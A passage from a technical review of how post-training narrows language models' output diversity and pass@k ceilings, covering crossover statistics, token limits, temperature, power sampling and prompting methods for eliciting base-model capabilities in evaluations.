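The Sheffield team also estimated how much of the narrowing came from removing wrong answers. On six tasks with automatic checkers, they measured diversity among all answers and among correct answers alone. If diversity fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.10 among correct ones, for example, they would count half of the narrowing as genuine, because that half remains when wrong answers are excluded.

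| Task | Share of the narrowing that persists among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Three sets of math problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right. On HumanEval, nearly all the variety lost in post-training came from wrong answers, while on the math problems more than half came from correct ones. But the amount of variety among correct answers is small in absolute terms. Counting near-duplicates as one, the base model's correct answers to a GSM8K problem had about 1.7 distinct meanings. The post-trained models' correct answers had between 1.3 and 1.6 on most of the six tasks.

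The HumanEval figure may be too low. Two programs can score as similar on a measure of meaning and still work differently, and a comparison of program structure suggested that Think's correct programs had become fairly uniform. The evidence for this is imperfect because it compares Think's score on HumanEval with the base model's score on MBPP.

RL-Zero shows that high diversity does not guarantee a high ceiling. It kept 93% of the base model's variety but solved only 49% to 61% of GSM8K problems on one attempt, compared with 93% for Think. With 16 attempts, every model solved between 94% and 97%, and the base model's extra variety gave it no advantage on these easy problems.

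Variety seems to have mattered more in the comparison of Think and Instruct on HumanEval. Think led on one attempt, by 87.7% to 81.2%, but Instruct led on 16, by 98.2% to 95.7%. The gap at 16 attempts is only about four of the 164 problems. Still, the order of two post-trained checkpoints can also change with k, so an evaluator who has both should sample both.

The study leaves the main question partly open, because different wording or program structure isn't necessarily a different way of solving a problem. If a model has ten ways to write the same loop and loses nine, its capability ceiling doesn't change. Sixteen samples are also too few to show what happened to solutions that appeared once in a thousand attempts, which are the ones an evaluator would use the base model to find.

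### Losing the ability to answer differently on request

A model that nearly always gives one answer by default might still give another when asked. Dierking and colleagues tested whether models keep this flexibility after training. They used questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values, such as individual freedom and loyalty to a group, favour different choices. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side, with a separate run for each side of six such conflicts.

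The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, which was the purpose of the training. But they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt described it and told them to answer from that side. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF, though the team didn't try every method on every model. It also extended to topics the training hadn't covered.

The researchers then asked the models which of the two options matched a described value, without asking them to adopt it. On most of the questions where a model failed to take the other side, it also failed this recognition test. Refusing to follow the instruction explained only a small share of the failures. Some checkpoints that had stopped choosing the opposing value's option could still argue for that value in their own words, which suggests that they still understood it. They may have learned to pick the trained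 side's option regardless of what a multiple-choice question asked. With further training, the written arguments declined as well.

The researchers briefly trained Llama checkpoints that had scored near zero on both tests, using only the recognition questions. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their trained preferences. The similar wording of the two kinds of prompt probably helped, but a few updates are unlikely to have taught the models both sides of six value conflicts from scratch. The models probably still had most of the knowledge, but prompting no longer brought it out.

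This experiment used deliberately one-sided training and asked about values rather than skills, so it doesn't show how much flexibility an ordinary chat model loses. But it weakens the assumption that a good enough prompt will reveal whatever a post-trained model can do. If an evaluator's prompts fail, a small amount of fine-tuning may be a better test than more prompts.

### Whether temperature or prompting brings variety back

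Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy to try. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more common.

Samplers apply temperature to every token, including the thousands that make no sense at that point in the text, rather than to whole strategies. If it acted on whole strategies, a temperature of 2 would raise B's share in the earlier example from 2% to 12.5%. But suppose that, at some point in the text, one sensible token has a probability of 0.99 and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At a temperature of 2, the nonsensical tokens together get 76% of the probability, so the text would become incoherent long before the model could finish a solution by strategy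 B.

Conjecture's post reports that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference to text-davinci-002's stock answer about bugs, and that 1.9 soon produced incoherent text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) tested the effect of temperature more carefully and found that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to be as varied as its training text. At that temperature, the model's text was less plausible, and less of it resembled the training data.

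*The Limits of Simulated Societies* reports a test at ordinary temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, the highest value tested, changed 7.1% of one survey-trained model's answers but increased its measure of spread only from 0.62 to 0.65. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that temperature applied to whole answers never changes their order of probability, so an answer that training has made less likely than a worse one stays less likely. A moderately higher temperature is still worth trying because it can raise pass@k somewhat, but it doesn't restore the base model's behavior.

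A prompting method called verbalised sampling has done better. The tester asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability, and then draws one from the list. This can work because a model may be able to describe alternatives that it rarely produces. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites experiments in which instruction-tuned models kept giving the same answer when asked for a random draw, and did so more at each stage of post-training. The same models could correctly describe the distribution they had been asked to draw from.

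*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaces some layers of post-trained models with the corresponding layers from before post-training, which requires access to both sets of weights. On open-ended questions with many correct answers, the modified models gave a wider range of answers than the ordinary post-trained models, even when both had the same verbalised-sampling prompt, and their answers remained mostly correct. The prompt alone therefore had not recovered all the variety that the earlier weights could supply.

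*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence for hard problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The model in this study writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With ordinary sampling, the model proved no more theorems in 64 attempts than in 32. When the prompts suggested different proof outlines, it kept proving new theorems as the number of attempts grew. Adding irrelevant comments to the prompts made it do worse, so the benefit didn't come from variation alone.

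The study doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the plateau, since a prover without that training might also have levelled off. The outlines also gave the model some help with the mathematics. But an attacker with relevant expertise could give the same kind of help, so an evaluator with 64 attempts should probably divide them among several suggested approaches instead of repeating one prompt. This works only for approaches the evaluator can think of.

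## Whether a pass@k crossover shows lost ability

When a starting checkpoint overtakes the model trained from it at large k, it may mean that training destroyed some ability. The curves can also cross because the starting checkpoint makes more lucky guesses, because the test has too few problems, or because a token limit cuts off one model's answers more often than the other's. Researchers have raised all of these objections, but they don't explain every crossover.

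### Counting only sound reasoning

When only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess counts as correct, and more attempts give a base model more chances to make one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought) are correct.

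Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up at moderately large k. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model led at every k up to 1,024. They conclude that the base model's ordinary pass@k scores included correct answers that its reasoning didn't support.

They also argue that RLVR should improve a model's reasoning even though it rewards only the answer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, unsound reasoning does so 20% of the time, and 30% of attempts are sound. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is 0.41. On average, attempts with sound reasoning score 0.49 above this and the others score 0.21 below it, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The argument assumes that each group of attempts is large enough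 for these averages to hold, but the groups used in practice are too small for rare solutions.

The measure's weak point is the judge. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to grade the reasoning, and they report that manual checks supported its grades. But the result depends on the judge grading both models equally fairly, even though they write very differently. Reasoning must be complete as well as accurate to count, and a base model's terse solution may skip steps without being a guess. If the base model finds a valid solution once in 256 attempts on average, and the judge rejects half of those solutions as incomplete, its chance of at least one credited success in 256 attempts falls from 63% to 39%. A bias of this size could make a crossover disappear. It would help to have people grade a random sample of each model's rare successes without knowing which model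 wrote them.

Most of the rare successes that Yue and colleagues read had valid reasoning, so guessing probably explains only part of what base models gain from many attempts. It is unclear how large that part is. The quality of the reasoning doesn't matter for an exploit that a program has confirmed to work.

### Counting only problems solved often enough

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) deals with guessing by setting a minimum success rate. Its measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems a model solves in at least a fraction τ (tau) of its attempts. At τ = 0.2, a problem counts only if the model solves it in at least one in five attempts.

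One of their examples is a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Someone who knew those values and picked at random would have a nearly 99% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 128 attempts. The starting checkpoint solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, which is very weak evidence that it understands probability.

The two measures are closely related:

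pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, taken from τ = 0 to τ = 1

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with more weight on low thresholds as k grows. At k = 1 every threshold counts equally, but at k = 256 thresholds below 0.01 carry 92% of the weight. A model that leads at every threshold therefore leads at every k, so pass@k curves can cross only if the Cover@τ curves do.

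On probability problems unlike those used in training, the starting checkpoint was well ahead of the trained models at large k and at thresholds below 0.01. By a threshold of 0.025 its coverage had dropped sharply. The averages over five kinds of problem, again unlike the training problems, show how seldom it was reliable:

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
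| Trained with GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Trained with KL-Cov, a method meant to preserve variety | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The starting checkpoint here was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not a true base model.

A minimum success rate is also a crude way to exclude guesses. Coin flips answer half of yes-or-no questions correctly and would pass at τ = 0.2, so the threshold has to be above the rate that guessing would achieve. A model that writes a working exploit in 1% of attempts fails at τ = 0.025, yet an attacker who can test 256 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting one. Cover@τ is useful for judging the risk from someone who can't recognise a right answer and needs the model to be reliable, but it can't show whether training has removed a rare ability, because it excludes problems the model solves less often than τ.

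A simpler remedy is to use problems whose answers are hard to guess. All 1,060 competition problems in Yang's main test have free-form numbers or expressions as answers. Some crossovers appear on these problems too, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

### What it takes to establish a crossing

Published crossovers usually consist of two curves, sometimes with an error bar at each k. Yang explains why such error bars can't establish that the curves cross. A crossing requires the trained model to be both ahead at some k and behind at some larger k. Estimates at neighbouring values of k also come from the same attempts, so one lucky success can shift a long stretch of the curve. Fifty consecutive points where the trained model is behind may therefore amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

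Yang's method averages the per-problem difference between the two models. To estimate how much the result could vary by chance, it gives each problem a random weight that stays the same at every k, recalculates the whole curve, and repeats this thousands of times. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. A crossing counts as established only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

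Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR checkpoints, using 1,000 problems and token limits of about 3,000 to 16,000. Six of the nine had pass@k curves that visibly crossed those of their starting checkpoints, but only one, a model trained from Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion. Its band dropped below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. One such narrow pass in nine tests could easily be luck, and it doesn't hold after correcting for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used this model and three others for their mathematics curves. The other three also crossed visibly, but none met the criterion.

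However, a test of this size could easily miss a real crossing. One of the nine models was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers say that prolonged reinforcement learning widened the range of problems it can solve. Yang estimates that if ProRL's true loss was about as large as it appeared, 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each gave only a 14% chance of establishing the crossing. Detecting the loss alone with 80% probability would take about 8,000 problems. The results for Yue and colleagues' four models are therefore best read as inconclusive. All four crossed in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they were tested on the same problems and three belong to the same family, so the four results aren't independent.

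### How token limits change the verdict

RLVR often teaches a model to finish its answers within the limit, while the starting checkpoint may still be writing when the limit cuts it off. A low limit then makes the trained model look better than it is. Yang ran DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model, against its starting checkpoint, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

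| Token limit | Answers cut off, starting checkpoint | Answers cut off, DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Its lead at the largest k | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | No crossing |
| About 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | Visible, not established |
| About 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | Established |

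DeepScaleR's lead on one attempt shrank by more than half from the lowest token limit to the highest, so most of its apparent gain at 8,000 tokens came from the starting checkpoint running out of tokens. The change in verdict between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens matters less than it seems, because the curves visibly cross at both limits and the runs used different numbers of attempts. On another 500 problems at 16,000 tokens, DeepScaleR stayed ahead up to k = 64.

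A low token limit can also produce the opposite error. On programming problems with an 8,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat the starting checkpoint on one attempt, and neither scored significantly below it at any k. A 2,000-token limit cut off half of the starting checkpoint's answers and 61% to 82% of the trained models'. Both trained models then scored significantly below the starting checkpoint at every k up to 64. A tester who didn't record the limit would have concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models worse at programming.

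Raising the token limit doesn't always help. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers at 8,000 tokens and 77% at 32,000, and its one-attempt score stayed at about 4%. It was evidently running on without end rather than needing more tokens to finish its reasoning. Its RLVR-trained version led at every k up to 128, but much of that lead may come from having learned to stop. Before treating such a gap as a difference in mathematical ability, a tester should read some of the unfinished answers and try a prompt or stopping rule that suits the base model better.

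### Where the crossings hold up

Half of the 1,000 problems came from DeepScaleR's own training data, so Yang assembled the 1,060 competition problems as a cleaner test, removing any that overlapped with that data. Four RLVR models and their starting checkpoints made 128 attempts at each problem, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens:

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Established crossing |
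|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes; falls behind between k = 11 and k = 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes; falls behind between k = 12 and k = 63 |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Truncation can't explain the two established crossings, because it put the starting checkpoint at a disadvantage. The limit still cut off 7.8% of the starting checkpoint's answers and under 1% of the trained models', yet the starting checkpoint scored higher at large k.

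The 7-billion-parameter models didn't cross, but size may not be the reason, because they also had different training data and recipes. All four runs began from distilled models, so they can't show how a true base model would compare with a version trained from it.

For that comparison, Yang trained five models from one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO with different group sizes or a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model, and the fifth was fine-tuned on 1,405 problems with reference solutions. Every model made 256 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems, then 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

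With one attempt, the GRPO model trained with groups of eight led the base model by 23 points, and the fine-tuned model led the base model by 12. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model between k = 178 and k = 234, and at k = 4,096 they were still behind by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The fine-tuned model never fell behind, and at k = 4,096 it was 24 problems ahead. This fits the earlier evidence that learning from outside solutions can raise the ceiling, although in Zhai and colleagues' search task, imitation greatly narrowed the agent's range of searches. The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on what the examples contain.

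The losses in the GRPO runs are small and only partly established. Only the run with groups of eight met Yang's criterion, and by k = 4,096 even its band included zero. The four runs also share a base model and a set of problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Each run lasted only 100 updates, while ProRL and DeepScaleR trained for many times longer. Still, the runs suggest that reinforcement learning from a true base model can slightly lower pass@k at large k. The gain of 23 points on a single attempt outweighs a loss of at most 17 problems in 3,000, unless those 17 include the problem the evaluator is worried about.

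### Problems that settle on a wrong answer

Two AIME 2024 problems from a real pass@k crossover show how differently training can affect individual problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL, which was trained from it, solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The drop to zero is very unlikely to be luck, because if the success rate had stayed at 14 in 128, the chance of 128 failures in a row would be less than one in a million.

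The average success rate on one attempt at these two problems rose from 11% to 41%. With 128 attempts, though, the starting checkpoint solved both and ProRL solved only one. In every comparison, Yang found that problems that had been equally hard for the starting checkpoint responded very differently to training. Reinforcement learning therefore does not simply help with easy problems and hurt on hard ones.

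Yang's explanation is that training strengthens whichever answers are already common, so the outcome depends on how probability is spread over the wrong answers. Suppose the right answer to each of two problems has a probability of 11%. On the first problem, the other 89% is spread evenly over 89 wrong answers, and on the second it all goes to one wrong answer. If training sharpened the model by squaring every probability and rescaling, the right answer would rise to 58% on the first problem and fall to 1.5% on the second. Rewarding right answers counteracts this, but a small group of attempts at the second problem may contain no right answer to reward.

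At k = 128, the gap between two models that each made 128 attempts is the number of problems gained minus the number lost. ProRL solved 11 problems that its starting checkpoint never solved and lost 33, about 3% of the total. DeepScaleR gained 12 and also lost 33. Yang emphasizes that the crossovers vanish when these lost problems are removed, which has to happen at the largest k because only the gains are left.

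Some of the 33 losses are probably bad luck. A model with a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 128 times in a row about 37% of the time. But if luck were the only cause, gains should be about as common as losses, and a split as uneven as 33 losses to 11 gains would occur well under 1% of the time. The loss is real, but 3% may overstate the share of problems that training put out of reach.

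According to Yang, the average hard problem improves. Among the hardest problems, that average depends on large gains by a minority:

| Starting checkpoint's successes in 128 attempts | Problems | DeepScaleR: improved / fell to zero | ProRL: improved / fell to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 41% / 59% | 41% / 44% |
| 2 | 22 | 32% / 32% | 36% / 32% |
| 3–4 | 20 | 60% / 20% | 55% / 30% |
| 5–8 | 26 | 50% / 19% | 62% / 12% |

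Of the 49 problems that the starting checkpoint solved once or twice, DeepScaleR had a higher success rate on 18 and ProRL on 19. In both cases, training left the success rate flat or lowered it on most of these problems. Evaluators who sample a base model many times are usually looking for successes this rare.

More than 99% of the trained models' answers to the lost problems ended normally rather than being cut off at the length limit, and a second check found no right answers that the first had missed. On a typical lost problem, the models gave the same wrong answer in more than half of their attempts, compared with about a third on other problems of similar difficulty. In about half of the cases that Yang could compare for DeepScaleR, this was the wrong answer that the starting checkpoint had given most often.

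One of these problems asks for the volume left in a unit cube after removing every point within a certain distance of a corner. Subtracting the eight corner pieces separately gives 89/125, but neighbouring pieces overlap, so the correct volume is 179/250. The trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. In the reasoning Yang quotes, it found the overlap, then questioned that finding and went back to 89/125.

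To check whether ProRL could still solve these problems on rare occasions, Yang gave it 4,352 attempts at each of 22 problems it had lost in the test with a 16,000-token limit. It never solved 13 of them, so its success rate on each of those is probably below one in a thousand. Yang then took nine lost problems and started ProRL's answers with the opening of a correct solution. ProRL never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens. When given the first 4,096, which was most of a typical solution, it succeeded in 17% of attempts, but nearly three-quarters of those successes came from a single problem, and five of the nine remained unsolved.

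For a tester who can only write prompts, the ability to solve these problems is lost at any realistic number of samples, but the weights may still contain what the model needs. Dierking and colleagues reversed a similar-looking loss in value judgements with brief fine-tuning. Running the same experiment on these mathematics problems would show whether training had erased the skill or only made it hard to elicit.

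### A crossover that rests on one problem

Small experiments are still offered as evidence that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can do. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compares Qwen3-14B with a version trained further by RLVR. The trained version scored 2.1 points higher than the original with one attempt, but lower with 64 attempts (0.633 versus 0.667). Verma concludes that RLVR sharpens a model without expanding its abilities, and says the result led him to cancel a longer training run.

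The test had 30 problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the starting checkpoint solved 20 and the trained version solved 19, so the crossover is a difference of one problem. By Yang's standard, this is only a visible crossing. The trained version would have had to lose six problems and gain none for the loss to be significant at the 5% level in a simple sign test. Even Yue and colleagues' count on AIME 2024, four problems lost and none gained, falls short of that, though their larger comparisons are harder to dismiss.

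Verma emphasizes the ten problems that neither model solved, arguing that reinforcement learning would have solved some of them if it expanded ability. But ProRL's gains in Yang's test came to about 1% of all problems. At that rate, a 30-problem test would include no newly solved problems about three-quarters of the time. Verma warns that the sample is small and calls the finding decisive only for his own setup. Even that claim is too strong, though the expense may still have justified cancelling the run.

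The starting checkpoint is also unclear. Verma calls it the base but identifies it only as Qwen3-14B, its developer's name for the post-trained release. The pretrained version is called Qwen3-14B-Base, so the experiment probably compares two post-trained models.

### Comparing two checkpoints fairly

With a fixed computing budget, adding problems usually helps more than adding attempts at each one. Extra attempts reduce the noise in each problem's score, but not the noise from which problems happen to be in the test. In one of Yang's calculations, about a million answers gave an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss when spread over 4,000 problems with 128 attempts per problem by each model, but a 49% chance when spread over 1,000 problems with 512 attempts.

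The tester still needs to run enough attempts to cover the largest k they want to make claims about. Yang tried to predict the results at k = 4,096 from the 256-attempt data, but the best estimates had the sign wrong for the fine-tuned model and one of the GRPO models. This is because 256 attempts can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, as both will usually produce no successes. With 4,096 attempts, the chance of solving the problem is 98% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower.

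Both checkpoints should have the same token limit, high enough that few answers from either reach it. The tester should report how many answers did reach it, and repeat part of the test with a higher limit to see whether the comparison changes. Where a right answer could be a guess, the tester should also check at least a sample of the rare successes.

Tests of dangerous capabilities often have only a few dozen tasks, far too few to detect an average loss of two points. But evaluators can compare the checkpoints task by task. A drop from 14 successes in 128 attempts to none is strong evidence that the success rate on that task fell, even after correcting for 40 such comparisons. Such a drop is easy to miss when the average rises, so evaluators with access to both checkpoints should publish both checkpoints' success counts for every task.

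## What sampling a base model reveals about later training

An evaluator sometimes has only a base model and wants to know what it could do after post-training. Developers face this question before paying for a long training run, as does anyone assessing an open-weight base model that other people will train. Sampling the base model many times on each task can help estimate this ceiling without any training. If the model sometimes solves a task, training can often make it do so reliably, but failure on every attempt is only weak evidence that training wouldn't help.

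### Getting a fair score from a base model

A base model continues text, so when given a plain question it may write more questions, or answer and then continue into an unrelated document. It may also solve the problem but leave out the box or tag that the checker uses to find the answer. An ordinary test marks all of these as wrong, and even brief post-training fixes most of them.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated formatting failures from real errors by grading every response twice. The strict grade required the right answer inside the expected tag, while the lenient grade required only the right answer. After a short run of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Its lenient accuracy rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is well within the margin of error, so the model had mostly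 learned to write the tag. In a much longer run, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the model's mathematics did eventually improve. The model had already been post-trained before these runs, and a true base model could lose even more marks to formatting.

Du and colleagues also measured how much worked examples in the prompt help:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, question only | 39.6% | 36.0% |
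| Before reinforcement learning, with worked examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, question only | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, with worked examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

The examples closed 97% of the gap between the base and trained models on GSM8K, but only 36% on the harder MATH-500 problems. They also lowered the trained model's MATH-500 score by 16 points, so giving both checkpoints the same examples would have shown no difference between them there. Each checkpoint should get the prompt that suits it best.

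Another way to help a base model is to use a format common in its training text, such as standard notation for chess. The details of the prompt probably matter too, because the model predicts the likely next move rather than the best one. A game record whose header names two grandmasters should lead to better play than one naming two beginners.

Changing the first word of a base model's answers can measurably change its score. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained with RLVR, using 120 AIME problems. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". When they made the base model do the same, its one-attempt score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's 19.3%. Starting with "Alright, I" raised it to only 11.6%. The base model's score varied by about two points between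 runs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Copying the trained model's other habits lowered the base model's score. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its score to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when a check was worth making, which inserting "Wait" at fixed points couldn't reproduce.

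### Favouring answers that are likely as a whole

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried to get better single answers from a base model without further training or a checker. Its method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power (mostly the fourth) and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours answers that already had a high probability.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it adjusts one token at a time, without accounting for what comes later. Suppose a model has three possible answers with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the second and third begin with the same word. That word has a 60% chance of coming first. A temperature of 0.25, which raises each token's probability to the fourth power, increases this to 84%, so the most likely answer appears only 16% of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth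 power makes that answer appear 61% of the time. In a mathematics problem, the shared word might be a popular first step that leads to several mediocre solutions.

Nobody can list every possible answer and its probability, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated revision:

1. The model writes the first 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The sampling program picks a random point in the text, and the model rewrites everything after it.
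3. The program keeps the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)⁴ × q(old)] / [p(old)⁴ × q(new)]). Here p is the base model's probability for a version, and q is the chance of producing that version as a rewrite of the other.
4. After ten rounds of revision, the model adds another 192 tokens and the program revises the longer text. This continues until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

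The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per problem, were as follows:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling gave 87% of the improvement that reinforcement learning did. But low temperature alone gave 67%, so a simple change of setting could produce much of what looked like the effect of training.

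Karan and Du's sampling method had its largest win over reinforcement learning on HumanEval, where it scored 73.2% to 13.4% with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The win is less impressive than it looks, because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems and may have done little for programming. The model's programming score fell during that training. Karan and Du also list the model among their base models, but it is already post-trained.

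Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens. With the same settings, this multiple grows in proportion to the answer's length, so it would be about 88 for answers ten times as long. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler with the same target distribution that runs 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well on 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a different paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, describes a sampler that restarts the text where the model is most uncertain about the next token instead of at random points. It reports better results from the same base models, so an estimate of what a base model can do depends partly on the sampler.

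Zhang and colleagues tested Karan and Du's method on three other base models and found much smaller benefits. On MATH-500, the method recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They compared it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, a stronger baseline than Karan and Du's ordinary sampling, which probably explains part of the difference.

Power sampling brought no consistent improvement on AIME. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% with it and 10.0% without it, compared with 23.1% for the trained model. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and roughly doubled the share that ended in repetition. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may also favour repetition.

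Power sampling also didn't help the base model solve more problems over several attempts. Given eight attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. An evaluator who has a checker would therefore probably do better to use the extra computing time for more ordinary attempts.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

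Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how well a base model's scores predict its results after further training. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints during the run. They then trained copies of each checkpoint with reinforcement learning alone, with SFT on one worked solution per problem, and with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They included eight worked examples in the prompts for the base checkpoints, which couldn't reliably follow a plain question.

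Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and MATH. This is useful but unsurprising, since the scores before and after reinforcement learning both tend to rise with more pretraining. The number of pretraining tokens might have predicted the later score almost as well.

However, the base score was not a ceiling, because reinforcement learning applied directly to a base checkpoint raised pass@32 on GSM8K as well as pass@1. Even with a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

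Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refined what it had learned. Without SFT, the model had to find solutions through its own attempts. A simpler explanation may be that reinforcement learning expanded the range of questions the model could solve only when SFT hadn't already done so. From about 10 billion pretraining tokens onwards, the two routes reached similar pass@8 and pass@32 scores.

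These results don't conflict with the crossovers found by Yue and colleagues and by Yang, because reinforcement learning could raise pass@32 and still lower pass@256. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while the models that Yang trained from a true base fell behind that base only after more than 170.

The same base checkpoint can also reach different ceilings depending on the training method and, for very early checkpoints, the random seed. SFT on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning did. In two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the reward rose almost identically during training, but one model improved greatly on GSM8K while the other barely improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. The main results use the successful runs. This instability had disappeared by 10 billion tokens, but for a weaker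 model, a single training run could make the base score seem a much better or worse predictor than it is.

### Which problems training fixes

Du and colleagues checked whether reinforcement learning had let the model solve any problems that the base model could not solve at all. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

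Most of these problems were not very hard for the base model. It solved them on 23.5% of attempts on average, and it solved 91% of them within 16 attempts. They were included because one particular attempt had failed. On harder problems, 64 samples could easily contain no correct answer, as was the case with 128 samples for the problems that ProRL gained in Yang's test.

Even for easy problems, 29 is a small sample. If 10% of the problems that training fixes were beyond the base model's reach in 64 attempts, a sample of 29 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. A forecaster also needs to know how many other problems the base model could sometimes solve but training failed to fix. The experiment doesn't show this because it only looked at problems that training fixed.

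Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, worked forwards from the starting checkpoints, using ten post-training runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and eight from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The main analysis covers competition problems that the starting checkpoint solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. Independent runs from the same checkpoint tended to improve the same problems, so there was a pattern to predict.

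The starting success rate was a poor predictor of how much the model improved on each problem. The correlation was 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Math and 0.19 for the distilled model, where 1 is a perfect match. Duan also tried other measurements, including the probability the checkpoint assigned to a correct solution and how often a larger model solved the problem. The best of these, alone or combined, accounted for 24% and 30% of the predictable differences in improvement, compared with 58% and 54% for accuracy after training. Accuracy after training is easier to predict because it includes what the model could already do.

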